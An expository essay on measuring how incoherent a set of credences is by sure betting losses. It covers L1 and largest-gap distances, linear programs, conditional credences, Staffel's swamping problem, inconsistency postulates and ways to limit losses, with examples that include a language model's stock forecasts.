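With the order reversed, the opponent chooses p first, and the bettor knows it when choosing the stakes. If each stake can be at most 1, the bettor does best to sell the agent a $1 bet wherever the agent's credence is above p and to buy one wherever it is below. The agent's average loss under p is then |c₁ − p₁| + … + |cₙ − pₙ|, which is the L1 distance from c to p. If the total stake can be at most 1, the bettor does best to put the whole dollar on the proposition where c and p differ most, and the agent's average loss is that difference. In both cases the opponent minimizes the loss by choosing the coherent assignment nearest to the agent's credences, and the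 loss is the distance to it.

The limit on stakes uses one norm, and the best reply produces its dual norm. The L1 norm and the maximum norm are dual to each other, so in the theorem a cap on the largest stake gives the sum of the differences, while a cap on the sum of the stakes gives the largest difference.

Putting the whole dollar on a single proposition is the bettor's best reply only when p is known. A bettor who moves first has to cover every world, and so must spread the money over several bets, as a Dutch book usually requires. In the table below, the total stake of $1 is split equally between the bets.

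| Credences | Sure loss with $1 on each bet (L1 distance) | Sure loss with $1 in total (largest gap) | A nearest coherent assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in q, 0.6 in not-q | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three runners | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.433, 0.533, 0.033 |
| The doctors' bounds of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 |

In the last row, someone who uses the doctors' figures as betting prices buys bets on the first two propositions for a total of $1.10 and sells a bet on the third for 80 cents. The payouts cancel, so they are certain to lose 30 cents.

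The geometry also explains why a bettor with a limited total stake sometimes ignores a proposition. Suppose the credence in the third runner is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The three credences now total 0.4 too much, but lowering each by a third of the excess would make the last one negative. If distance is measured by the largest gap, the nearest coherent assignment is 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The distance of 0.15 comes entirely from the first two runners, and a bettor can win that amount by putting 50 cents of the stake on each of them and nothing on the third.

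### Computing the best book

A linear program is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems routinely. For a total stake of at most 1, the best book is the solution to this one:

maximize L
subject to S₁(c₁ − w₁) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − wₙ) ≥ L for every world w,
and |S₁| + … + |Sₙ| ≤ 1.

The absolute values are harmless, since we can write each stake as an amount sold minus an amount bought, with neither below zero. The nearest coherent credences come from a second program, whose unknowns are a probability π(w) for each world and a single gap g:

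minimize g
subject to −g ≤ cᵢ − pᵢ ≤ g for every proposition i,
where pᵢ is the sum of π(w) over the worlds in which proposition i is true,
every π(w) is at least 0, and they all add up to 1.

If we instead limit the size of each stake to 1, the last line of the first program becomes −1 ≤ Sᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. The second program then has a separate gap for each proposition, and we minimize the sum of the gaps.

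The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value, and software that solves one usually provides the solution to the other. Each solution proves that the other is the best possible. The agent with credences 0.5 and 0.6 loses 5 cents in both worlds when the stake on each bet is 50 cents, so the distance can't be less than 0.05. The coherent credences 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.05 away, so no book with a total stake of $1 can guarantee a loss of more than 5 cents.

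Andrews and Sarkar applied the first program to a language model's probabilities for 14 statements about a stock's next daily return. In one especially incoherent case, the model gave 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to the range that combines them. The first two add up to 0.7833. The best book consisted of buying a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and selling a third of a unit on the wide one, with no bets on the other 11 statements. Its guaranteed profit was about 0.0111 per unit of total stake, a third of the difference between 0.8167 and 0.7833.

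As Finger points out, only the L1 and largest-gap distances lead to linear programs. The Euclidean distance needs a quadratic program. All these programs have an unknown or a constraint for each world, and the number of worlds can double with every proposition added, so the programs can become too large to solve.

### From closeness to small losses, and back

The theorem implies that slight incoherence exposes an agent to only a small sure loss relative to the total stake. If a single coherent assignment is within ε of the agent's credence in every proposition, then no set of bets with total stake S has a sure loss above εS. If ε is exactly the largest-gap distance, some set of bets with total stake S has a sure loss of exactly εS, so the bound can't be improved.

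This upper limit on the loss can be proved without the minimax theorem. Let p be the coherent assignment. The agent's average loss on a bet under p is the stake times the difference between the credence and p, which is at most ε times the size of the stake. The average total loss on all the bets is therefore at most εS. In at least one world the loss is no more than this average, and the sure loss can't exceed the loss in that world.

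To be close to coherence, an agent needs one coherent assignment that is close to all its credences at once. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in each runner winning a three-runner race. Each credence taken alone matches some probability distribution exactly, but every distribution differs from at least one of the three credences by at least 1/15. A bettor who sells the agent a $1 bet on each runner makes 20 cents, which is also 1/15 of the $3 staked.

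If someone with coherent credences rounds them to four decimal places, each reported credence is within 0.00005 of the original, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit of total stake. Andrews and Sarkar used this limit to check whether rounding could explain their results. The average profit against their main model was about 0.002, roughly 40 times the limit and too large for rounding to explain.

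By the same reasoning, if no single stake exceeds M, the sure loss is at most M times the L1 distance, and again some book reaches this maximum.

The theorem is an equality, so it also works in the other direction. If no book with a total stake of $1 can win more than 2 cents for certain, then some coherent assignment is within 0.02 of each of the agent's credences. This half of the theorem is harder to prove, and it does need the minimax step. It rules out an agent whose credences are far from coherent but who would lose only a little per dollar to the best possible bettor.

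The conclusion holds only if the bettor could have used any combination of bets. Someone who may bet on no more than two of the three runners can't make a certain profit from credences of 0.4 in each, because any two of those credences are coherent together. The conclusion also doesn't extend to propositions outside the set. As Andrews and Sarkar note, adding propositions can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it. Being close to coherence also doesn't make credences accurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

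### Conditional credences

De Bona and Finger's result also covers conditional credences, such as a credence of 0.4 in A given B. In the corresponding conditional bet, the agent pays 40 cents, receives $1 if A and B are both true, and gets the 40 cents back if B is false.

For these credences, the right quantity to measure isn't the plain difference between the agent's conditional credence q and the conditional probability p(A given B). It is the violation,

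p(A and B) − q × p(B).

The violation is the difference between p(A given B) and q, multiplied by p(B), so it is zero when q agrees with p. It equals the average payoff of a $1 conditional bet at price q, because the agent receives $1 if A and B are both true and pays q only if B is true. This average is linear in p, unlike p(A given B), which is a ratio, so the proof still works with violations in place of differences. The largest sure loss with stakes of at most 1 is therefore the smallest possible sum of the absolute violations. For an unconditional credence, the condition is certain, so the violation is the difference between p(A) and q.

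De Bona and Staffel give the example of an agent with credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.8 in B, 0.2 in not-B, and 0.4 in A given B. The first four credences are coherent and imply a probability of 0.5 for A given B. The violation is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. To collect this amount, the bettor sells the agent a $1 bet on "A and B" for 40 cents and a 40-cent bet on not-B for 8 cents, and buys the $1 conditional bet for 40 cents. If B is false, the conditional bet is called off, and the agent gets back 40 of the 48 cents paid for the other two bets. If B is true, the two $1 bets cancel out and the agent loses the 8 cents paid for the bet on not-B.

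The factor p(B) weakens the link between small losses and closeness to coherence. For example, an agent might have credence 0.01 in B, 0.001 in "A and B", and 0.9 in A given B. The first two credences imply that the third should be 0.1. But the violation is only 0.001 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.008, so no book with stakes of up to $1 can guarantee a loss of more than 0.8 cents. An agent can therefore be almost impossible to exploit even if its credences conditional on unlikely events are far from coherent. The theorem rules this out for unconditional credences.

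### Distances and rates that don't match

The third step of the proof works for any norm, so the Euclidean distance also has a betting interpretation. It equals the largest sure loss when the squares of the stakes add up to at most 1. For the agent with credences 0.5 and 0.6, this allows stakes of about 71 cents on each bet and gives a sure loss of about 7 cents. The limit permits a single bet of $1, or a hundred bets of 10 cents each, totaling $10. A gambler with a fixed budget has a limit on the total, and a betting shop may limit each bet, but it is hard to think of anyone who would limit the sum of the squares.

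A more natural variation lets the maximum stake differ between propositions, as when some markets accept larger bets. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* has a version of the theorem for this case, where the sure loss is a weighted L1 distance in which each difference counts in proportion to the maximum stake on that proposition.

The rates of loss and gain are not plain distances. When an agent buys a bet, its exposure is the credence times the stake, so the same cap on exposure allows different stakes against agents with different credences. Credences in three runners that add up to 1.5 and credences that add up to 0.5 are both at an L1 distance of 0.5 from coherence, but the rates of loss are 1/3 and 1/5. The rate of gain can differ even between agents at the same distance on the same side of coherence. It is lower for three credences of 0.5 than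 for credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, although the L1 distance is 1/2 and the largest gap is 1/6 in both cases.

In some settings a rate is still a simple function of a distance. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a predictor whose current forecast differs from the forecast it expects to make after seeing more data. If D is the total variation distance between the two forecasts (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event), the most a bettor can be sure of winning is D/(1 + D) of the predictor's initial wealth. When the credences on a partition add up to more than 1, the rate of loss has the same form, with the L1 distance as D. In both cases the rate is slightly less than the distance when the distance is small.

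But no such guarantee holds in general for the rate of loss. An agent with credence 0.99 in a tautology is only 0.01 away from coherence, yet its rate of loss is 1.

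## Which measure captures how incoherent someone is overall?

The L1 and largest-gap distances each equal a sure loss under some limit on stakes, but they can rank the same two people in opposite orders. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) asked which measure best fits our judgments of how incoherent a person's credences are overall. She wanted to explain how people could approximate the laws of probability without fully obeying them.

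Her criticisms of the candidates show what she requires. A measure of overall incoherence should depend on how large an agent's errors are and register errors in every part of the agent's credences. It should also help us evaluate reasoning, so the score has to get worse when someone's thinking makes them more incoherent.

### Counting the coherent parts

Zynda's 1996 ordering compares agents by which parts of their credences are coherent when taken alone, rather than by distances or betting losses. Roughly, one agent is more coherent than another if the first is coherent on every set of propositions where the second is, and on at least one more. Many pairs of agents can't be compared, because each is coherent on some set where the other isn't.

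The ordering ignores how large each incoherence is. Suppose q and r are unrelated, and one agent has credence 0.501 in each of q, not-q, r and not-r. Another agent has credence 0.9 in both q and not-q, but 0.5 in both r and not-r. Neither agent is coherent about q, but the second is coherent about r and the first isn't, so the ordering ranks the second as more coherent. Yet a bettor limited to $1 on each bet can be sure of winning 80 cents from the second agent and less than half a cent from the first.

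Zynda described someone whose credences are thoroughly incoherent but everywhere close to a probability function, and accepted that this person would do very badly on his account. He called closeness "a distinct sense of comparative coherence" and thought both senses deserved further work. Staffel grants that Zynda's ordering may have technical interest, but thinks it misses what we most naturally mean by a degree of incoherence. She seems right, at least for anyone who cares about betting losses.

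Logicians have a measure that is related to Zynda's approach but numerical. It counts minimal inconsistent sets, which are groups of probabilities that conflict but would no longer conflict if any one of them were removed. In an example from Finger, credences of 0.6 in x and 0.6 in not-x form one such set, and a credence of 0.1 in a contradiction forms another on its own. An agent with all three credences scores 2, which is an improvement on just calling the agent incoherent. But the score would still be 2 if the credences in x and not-x were 0.5 and 0.501.

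### The swamping problem

The neutral/sum measure, the largest sure loss per unit of total stake, does depend on the size of the errors. Staffel rejects it for a different reason. Her example is an agent with credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology. The first two credences add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1, and the third should be 1. A bettor can exploit either fault or both.

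| Bets | Sure loss ($) | Total stake ($) | Loss per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $1 bets on p and not-p | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Buy a $1 bet on the tautology | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All three bets | 0.20 | 3 | 0.067 |

The best rate comes from betting on the tautology alone, so the neutral/sum measure is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the agent's credences in p and not-p were coherent, or if both were 0.6. Staffel calls this the swamping problem, because the worst fault alone determines the measure.

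When a bettor merges two books, both the losses and the stakes add up, so the new rate is an average of the two old rates, weighted by each book's share of the total stake. In the table, two thirds of the combined stake has a rate of 0.05 and one third has a rate of 0.10, so the combined rate is 0.067. Because the new rate is an average, adding a book on an unrelated subject can't raise it above the higher of the two old rates. Even adding a second fault exactly as bad as the first leaves the measure unchanged.

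The neutral/max measure divides by the largest single stake instead. Once the bettor has placed one $1 bet, further bets of up to $1 leave the divisor unchanged, so the bettor gains by exploiting every fault. The agent's degree of incoherence by this measure is 0.2, which is also the L1 distance from coherence.

Swamping matters most when we use a measure to judge reasoning. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a tautology and is otherwise coherent. After some thought, the agent raises this credence to 0.92, but also raises its credence in both answers to each of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions from 0.5 to 0.58. The neutral/sum measure falls from 0.1 to 0.08, which looks like progress, but the L1 distance rises from 0.1 to 1.68.

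The L1 distance is also a sensible guide for agents who form new opinions without fixing their old ones. De Bona and Staffel explain that such an agent can always find a credence in the new proposition that doesn't increase this distance. The agent can do so by taking a coherent assignment as close as possible to their existing credences and choosing a credence in the new proposition that is coherent with it. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three runners is at a distance of 0.5 from coherence. Any credence from 0.8 to 1 in "the first or the second will win" keeps the distance at 0.5, whereas a credence of 0.7 increases it to 0.6.

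The largest-gap distance also allows agents to add credences safely, but it is much too permissive. The same agent, whose largest gap is 1/6, could adopt credences of 0.65 in heads and 0.65 in tails for an unrelated coin without changing that distance. The L1 distance would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel gives a general recipe for choosing a measure, which Konek quotes. The recipe is to identify a value that coherence promotes, find a way in which an agent can have more or less of it, and then choose a distance such that getting closer to coherence delivers more of it. If the value is protection from sure loss, the recipe leads to the L1 distance when no single stake can exceed 1, and to the largest-gap distance when the total stake can't exceed 1. Since the recipe supports either distance depending on the limit, the case for L1 depends on the swamping examples.

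Coherence may also be only one of the norms that apply to a person's credences. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, describes two strategies Staffel considers for this. The bundle strategy measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the norms at once, while the piecemeal strategy measures the distance from each norm separately. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads one time in five, but has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. These credences are coherent, but if another norm requires credences to match known chances, the only permitted credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, and the L1 distance to them is 0.6.

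### When the worst fault is the right thing to measure

The neutral/sum measure gives the amount that a bettor with a fixed total stake can be sure of winning, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. Such a bettor should put everything into the most profitable book and ignore the rest, so for this purpose the worst fault should outweigh the others. Also, no credence is off by more than the largest gap, whereas an L1 distance of 2 might come from two credences that are each off by 1 or from 2,000 that are each off by 0.001.

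For a large set of propositions, the L1 distance can give a surprising ranking. Consider two people with opinions about 1,000 coins. One has credence 0.501 in heads and 0.501 in tails for every coin. The other has credence 0.9 in heads and 0.9 in tails for a single coin, and 0.5 in each for the other 999.

| | L1 distance | Largest gap | Sure loss on a total stake of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly off about every coin | 2 | 0.001 | $2 |
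| Badly off about one coin | 0.8 | 0.4 | $800 |

By the L1 distance, the first person is two and a half times as incoherent as the second. This is correct as a total, but many people would call the second person more incoherent, and a bettor would much rather bet against the second person unless each bet had a low limit. Staffel's examples have only a few propositions, where adding up the faults seems natural, and they are a less convincing guide to cases with thousands.

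So the right measure depends on what we mean by "overall". The L1 distance is suitable if we want to total an agent's faults, or if the bettor can bet up to the same limit on each subject. The largest gap is better if the bettor's total stake is limited, or if we want a guarantee about each credence.

### Repetitions and averages

An additive measure can also count the same fault more than once. De Bona and Staffel assign credences to sentences instead of propositions, so an agent can have different credences in two logically equivalent sentences. This is more realistic, but it means the list can contain the same claim in different words. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in "it will rain or it won't". If we add "it won't rain or it will", also with credence 0.9, the L1 distance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. We could keep adding tautologies indefinitely, and each one with credence 0.9 would increase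 the distance by another 0.1, while the largest gap would stay at 0.1.

Repetition doesn't always have this effect. An agent with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q is 0.1 from coherence. If we list q twice, the distance is still 0.1, because a bettor who can stake only $1 on not-q has no use for a second bet on q. But if we list both sentences twice, the distance is 0.2. The measure therefore depends on which sentences we repeat, even when the repetition adds no information about the agent.

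An obvious remedy is to divide the L1 distance by the number of propositions. The agent with credence 0.9 in one tautology then has an average error of 0.1, which stays the same however many equivalent tautologies we add at the same credence. For the two people with opinions about coins, we divide both totals by 2,000, so their averages are 0.001 and 0.0004, in the same order as before.

But averaging lets an agent improve its score without correcting any errors, just by adding coherent opinions. If the agent forms nine coherent opinions about unrelated matters, the average error drops from 0.1 to 0.01, but a bettor can still win 10 cents with a $1 bet on the tautology.

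None of these measures fairly compares people who have opinions about different things. If one person has credences in three propositions and another has credences in 300, the second person has far more opportunities to add to the L1 distance. They also have more opportunities to make one serious mistake, which would raise the largest gap but can have little effect on an average taken over many correct opinions. Comparisons are much more reliable when both people have credences in the same propositions, or when we follow one person's credences in a fixed set over time.

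### Three postulates that can't all hold

Computer scientists took a different approach to choosing a measure. They wrote down general properties, called postulates, that any measure of inconsistency should have, and then checked which measures had them. Three of these concern us here:

- **Consistency:** the measure is zero if and only if the probabilities are consistent.
- **Independence:** removing a probability that belongs to no minimal inconsistent set leaves the measure unchanged. Such a probability is called free.
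- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the measure.

De Bona and Finger proved that no measure can satisfy all three, though they sound harmless. Thimm's earlier *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* states that one measure does.

De Bona's example of the doctors shows why. The first doctor gave both symptoms together a probability of at least 60 percent, the second gave the first symptom without the other at least 50 percent, and the third gave the first symptom, with or without the other, at most 80 percent. The first two bounds conflict, and the third is compatible with each of them separately, so the third is free. By independence, the measure must be the same for all three bounds as for the first two.

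Suppose the first doctor's figure falls gradually from 60 to 50 percent. While it is above 50, the first two bounds add up to more than 100 percent and the third remains free, so the measure for all three bounds equals the measure for the first two. At 50 percent, the first two bounds become consistent, and the consistency postulate makes their measure zero. By continuity, their measure approaches zero as the figure approaches 50, so the measure for all three must also be zero at 50. But the three bounds are still inconsistent, because the first two now imply that every patient has the first symptom, and the third allows at most 80 percent. The consistency postulate therefore requires the measure for all three to be above zero.

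Finger recommends giving up independence because the other two postulates have more intuitive appeal. Minimal inconsistent sets don't capture every conflict. In a second version of the example, De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* describes an engineer who wants to invite only the doctors responsible for the inconsistency to a meeting. If the engineer invites the first two, they might agree on 50 percent each and go home without anyone noticing a conflict with the third doctor.

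De Bona and Finger replace independence with a weaker postulate, i-independence, which depends on how we could repair the probabilities. A repair widens some of the bounds until they are all consistent, and a minimal repair doesn't widen any bound further than it has to. A probability is innocuous if every minimal repair leaves it unchanged. Under i-independence, removing an innocuous probability doesn't change the measure. The third doctor's bound is free but not innocuous, because one minimal repair lowers the first bound to 50 percent, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third to 100 percent. The postulate therefore allows the measure to change when we remove the third bound, and the L1 distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

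Every distance in the p-norm family satisfies consistency, continuity and i-independence, so these postulates don't settle the choice between the L1 and largest-gap distances. They do rule out counting minimal inconsistent sets, which violates continuity because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as credences of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.5001. They also rule out the average error, which violates i-independence because removing an innocuous opinion, such as a coherent one about an unrelated coin, raises the average.

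### Other loss functions

Under the L1 distance, an incoherent agent's credences often have several nearest coherent assignments, so the distance alone doesn't determine what the agent should believe instead. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a class of measures that avoids this problem. They use a function to measure the dissimilarity between an agent's credence c in an event and a candidate probability p. They add up the dissimilarities over all the events and define incoherence as the smallest total for any coherent assignment.

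The dissimilarity function must meet three conditions. It is zero only when p equals c. It can't jump upward when p reaches a value it has been approaching (lower semicontinuity). It is strictly convex in p wherever it is finite, so at the midpoint of two different values of p, it is lower than its average at those two values. If any coherent assignment has a finite total, exactly one has the smallest total. If there were two, the assignment halfway between them would also be coherent and would have a lower total than either.

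The squared difference meets these conditions, but the absolute difference used in the L1 distance doesn't, because it isn't strictly convex. Another function that qualifies is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)).

This is the extra surprise we should expect if we predict an event with probability c when its true probability is p, where surprise is the logarithm of 1 over the probability we gave to what happened. It treats an error near 0 or 1 as more serious than an error of the same size near 0.5. For a proposition and its negation, credences of 0.51 and 0.51 and credences of 0.98 and 0.04 are both at an L1 distance of 0.02 from coherence. But the divergence is about 0.0004 for the first pair and 0.0035 for the second, almost nine times as large. A credence of 0 in a tautology makes the total infinite, even though a bettor limited to a $1 stake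 could win only $1 by exploiting that credence.

The choice of function also determines how several estimates of the same event's probability are combined, such as those from different experts. Suppose one expert gives 0.5 and another gives 0.9. Minimizing the divergence gives the geometric mean of their odds, so odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If we swap p and c in the formula, the nearest probability is the plain average, 0.7. Hess and Levine give a statistical justification for the swapped version. If each expert reports the frequency of an event in their own independent trials, and we weight the experts by their numbers of trials, it gives the maximum likelihood estimate. Under the L1 distance, all values from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally near.

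These totals still count repeated beliefs separately. For groups of experts who are each coherent, Hess and Levine propose a further requirement, content invariance, under which restating a belief makes no difference. If a meteorologist gives a 40 percent chance of rain and a 70 percent chance of clouds, we can infer a 30 percent chance of clouds without rain, so the score shouldn't depend on whether the meteorologist mentions that too. One way to achieve this is to average the dissimilarities over every event whose probability follows from what the expert has stated. With a plain sum, a single additional belief could double the expert's influence, because it can double the number of such events.

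This solution doesn't work for one incoherent person. Credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q imply that the probability of q is both 0.5 and 0.4, so they don't provide a single set of implied probabilities to average over. Anyone measuring that person's incoherence has to decide which propositions to include and whether to count equivalent ones separately.

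## Does slight incoherence guarantee only slight losses?

If an agent's credences stay fixed, slight incoherence exposes it to only slight sure losses relative to the stakes. By De Bona and Finger's theorem, an agent whose largest gap is 0.01 can't be certain to lose more than $10 on bets with a total stake of $1,000, and halving the gap halves the limit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures how exploitable a set of stated probabilities is by the sure loss per unit of total stake.

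But most people who bet want to know what share of their money they will lose, or how much they will have left after years of betting, rather than their loss per unit of stake. A loss that is tiny per unit of stake can be ruinous by either measure, and it can occur even when the agent's beliefs contain a large error.

### Many small errors

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely lottery tickets will win, and an agent has credence 0.002 in each ticket instead of the coherent 0.001, so each credence is off by only 0.001. A bettor sells the agent a $1 bet on every ticket, so the agent pays $2 and gets back $1. The total stake is $1,000, so the loss per unit of stake is 0.001, as the theorem requires, but the agent has still lost half of what it paid.

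A bet on a long shot costs far less than its stake, so a loss can be tiny compared with the stakes but large compared with the money spent. In the table below, every credence is too high by 0.001, and the agent buys a $1 bet on each outcome.

| Equally likely outcomes | Coherent credence | Agent's credence | Total price ($) | Share of the price lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 1.002 | 0.2% |
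| 10 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11.00 | 91% |

The L1 distance would have been some warning about the lottery, since 1,000 errors of 0.001 add up to 1. But the size of the errors relative to the credences determines the share of the money lost.

Suppose the agent only buys bets, and each of its credences is at most 1 + δ times the corresponding value in some coherent assignment p. If the agent pays P in total, its average return under p is at least P/(1 + δ). It gets back at least that much in at least one world, so it can't be certain to lose more than a share δ/(1 + δ) of what it paid. In the lottery, each credence is twice the coherent value, so δ is 1 and the limit is one half. If the credences were only 1 percent too high, the limit would be just under 1 percent, however many tickets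 there were.

The argument also works when the agent sells bets. A seller with credence c risks 1 − c per dollar of stake, so the condition becomes 1 − c ≤ (1 + δ)(1 − p). If both conditions hold for every proposition, the sure loss is at most δ/(1 + δ) of the agent's total exposure.

### Prices close to zero

No value of δ is large enough if the coherent credence is 0 and the agent's isn't. An agent with credence 0.001 in a contradiction will pay a tenth of a cent for a $1 bet that can't win, and so loses 100 percent of the price. It would still lose 100 percent with a credence of one in a million.

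A spending limit does not help here. If the agent has $100 and will accept any stake, the bettor can take all of it by selling the agent one bet on the contradiction with a stake of $100,000. With a $1 limit on the total stake, the agent would lose a tenth of a cent.

The rate of loss jumps here, as it does for a credence just below 1 in a tautology. The loss and the agent's exposure both equal the credence times the stake, so their ratio stays at 1 until the credence reaches 0. The neutral measure divides the loss by the stake alone, so it falls smoothly to 0 with the credence.

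The neutral/sum measure is continuous for any set of credences because it is the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent assignment. If no credence changes by more than d, that distance changes by at most d. Andrews wants a continuous measure to use as a penalty when training language models, and he notes that some indices of irrational preferences are discontinuous.

De Bona and Staffel consider the exposure-based measures best suited to contingent claims, meaning claims that could be true or false. This restriction is hard to follow because agents can't always recognize a contradiction. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* points out that no computable function gives probability 0 to every contradiction and 1 to every tautology in a language as rich as first-order logic, in which mathematicians can state most of their theories. Any agent that computes a credence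 for every sentence of such a language will therefore misprice at least one contradiction or tautology. Its rate of loss will then be 1, the maximum, so the measure can't be used to compare these agents.

### Repeated rounds

A small loss in each round can add up to a large one over a lifetime. Suppose an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation sum to about 1.01, so that it pays $1 for a pair of bets that returns 99 cents. In each round, the agent spends all its wealth on such a pair for a new proposition. After n rounds it has 0.99ⁿ of its original wealth, which is about half after 69 rounds and less than 1 percent after 459.

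Over repeated bets, being less incoherent only delays the loss. An agent that loses 0.1 percent of its wealth per round has half left after 693 rounds, and one that loses 0.01 percent per round reaches that point after about 6,900. If an agent loses a small fraction r of its wealth per round, it loses half in roughly 0.69/r rounds.

This is consistent with the theorem, because each round adds new stakes. If the first agent starts with $100 and keeps reusing its money, it spends about $5,000 on bets over the 69 rounds. It loses about $50, which is 1 percent of what it spent.

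If stakes are unlimited, a slightly incoherent bettor can be made to lose any amount in a single round. Limiting stakes to $1,000 a day doesn't cap the total loss if the number of days is unlimited.

An agent whose incoherence fades over time can still lose nearly everything if it fades too slowly. Suppose the agent loses 1/100 of its wealth in the first round, 1/101 of what remains in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on. After n rounds it has 99/(99 + n) of its original wealth, so half is gone after 99 rounds and nearly all of it in the long run. But if the losses are 1/100², 1/101², 1/102² and so on, the agent never loses more than 1 percent in total. To avoid ruin, an agent that keeps staking everything needs its rates of loss to add up to a finite total, not just to approach zero.

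### Large errors about rare conditions

A serious error can also produce almost no sure loss. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant has credence 0.002 that an alarm will sound today, and credence 0.001 that it will sound with nothing wrong. These imply a credence of 0.5 that nothing is wrong, given that the alarm sounds. But the operator's conditional credence is 0.9, which is 0.4 too high.

A bettor exploits this by selling the operator a $1 conditional bet and hedging it with two ordinary bets. The table gives the operator's gains in dollars.

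| Operator's bet | Alarm, nothing wrong | Alarm, something wrong | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $1 bet that nothing is wrong, given an alarm, for $0.90 | +0.1000 | −0.9000 | 0 |
| Sells a $1 bet on "alarm and nothing wrong" for $0.001 | −0.9990 | +0.0010 | +0.0010 |
| Buys a $0.90 bet on an alarm for $0.0018 | +0.8982 | +0.8982 | −0.0018 |
| Total | −0.0008 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |

The operator's sure loss is the error of 0.4 multiplied by the 0.002 credence in an alarm, which is less than a tenth of a cent. No other book with stakes of up to $1 can guarantee a larger loss.

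The error matters much more on a day when the alarm sounds. If the operator ignores an alarm when at least 80 percent confident that nothing is wrong, a credence of 0.9 means ignoring it, whereas 0.5 would mean sending someone to look. A safety inspector who judged the operator's beliefs by the sure loss would find almost nothing wrong. Dividing the loss by the credence in the condition would be a better measure, since 0.0008/0.002 gives the error of 0.4.

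### Limiting the stakes

An agent that can't make itself coherent may still be able to limit its losses, most directly by capping the total stake of all the bets it will ever make. If its largest gap is 0.01 and its lifetime cap is $10,000, it can't be certain to lose more than $100. The cap must cover every bettor and every round, because a separate cap for each bettor would let several bettors each take the maximum, and a cap on each bet would let losses grow with the number of propositions.

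A cap also rules out good bets. Suppose the agent could stake $1 million on bets from which it correctly expects to make 5 cents per dollar. With the cap, its expected profit is $500 instead of $50,000. Without the cap, even if a sharp bettor sold it another $1 million of bets, its sure loss on those would be at most $10,000. The cap does more harm than good in this example, and it makes sense only if sharp bettors are common compared with honest opportunities. Many important decisions, such as whether to have an operation, can't be scaled down anyway.

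### A gap between buying and selling prices

An agent can also protect itself by buying bets only at a price h below its credence and selling them only at a price h above it. This costs the bettor h per dollar staked, so if the largest gap is ε, the agent's sure loss per dollar of total stake falls from ε to ε − h. The sure loss disappears once h reaches ε, because some coherent assignment then lies between the agent's buying and selling prices for every proposition, and under that assignment no trade gives the bettor a profit on average.

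In the lottery, an h of 0.001 is enough to prevent a certain loss, because the agent then buys at 0.001 and sells at 0.003, and its buying prices add up to exactly 1. The same h protects the agent with credence 0.001 in a contradiction, because that agent would now pay nothing for the bet. If h is only 0.0005, the lottery agent buys at 0.0015, pays $1.50 for the full set of tickets and gets back $1. Its loss per unit of stake is half what it would be with no margin, but it still loses a third of what it pays.

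A single coherent assignment must have a value in every price range. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in each of three runners winning a race, and buys bets at 0.35 and sells them at 0.45. Each range is coherent on its own, but the buying prices add up to 1.05, above Schervish and colleagues' limit of 1 for a partition. An agent who buys a $1 bet on each runner is therefore certain to lose 5 cents. To avoid a sure loss, the agent needs an h of at least 1/15, the largest gap between its credences and the closest coherent ones, which are 1/3 each.

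Price gaps make the agent turn down trades it considers favorable. With an h of 0.05, someone who values a bet at 50 cents won't pay 47 cents for it. The lottery agent won't pay more than half what it thinks a ticket is worth. Gaps also don't help with a choice the agent can't decline, such as whether to evacuate before a storm.

It is also hard to know how wide to make the gap. Calculating ε requires a linear program that may be too large to solve, and the result applies only to the propositions included in it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about the joint movements of two stocks to their questions about each stock, the sure profit against their main language model rose by an average of 0.0024 per unit of total stake. A gap just wide enough for the separate forecasts would often have been too narrow for the larger set.

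### Refusing to complete a package

An agent could keep its prices but check each offer against the bets it already holds, and refuse any bet that would make a loss certain. This prevents every Dutch book, at least if the agent can check all the possible worlds, but it does much less to protect the agent's money.

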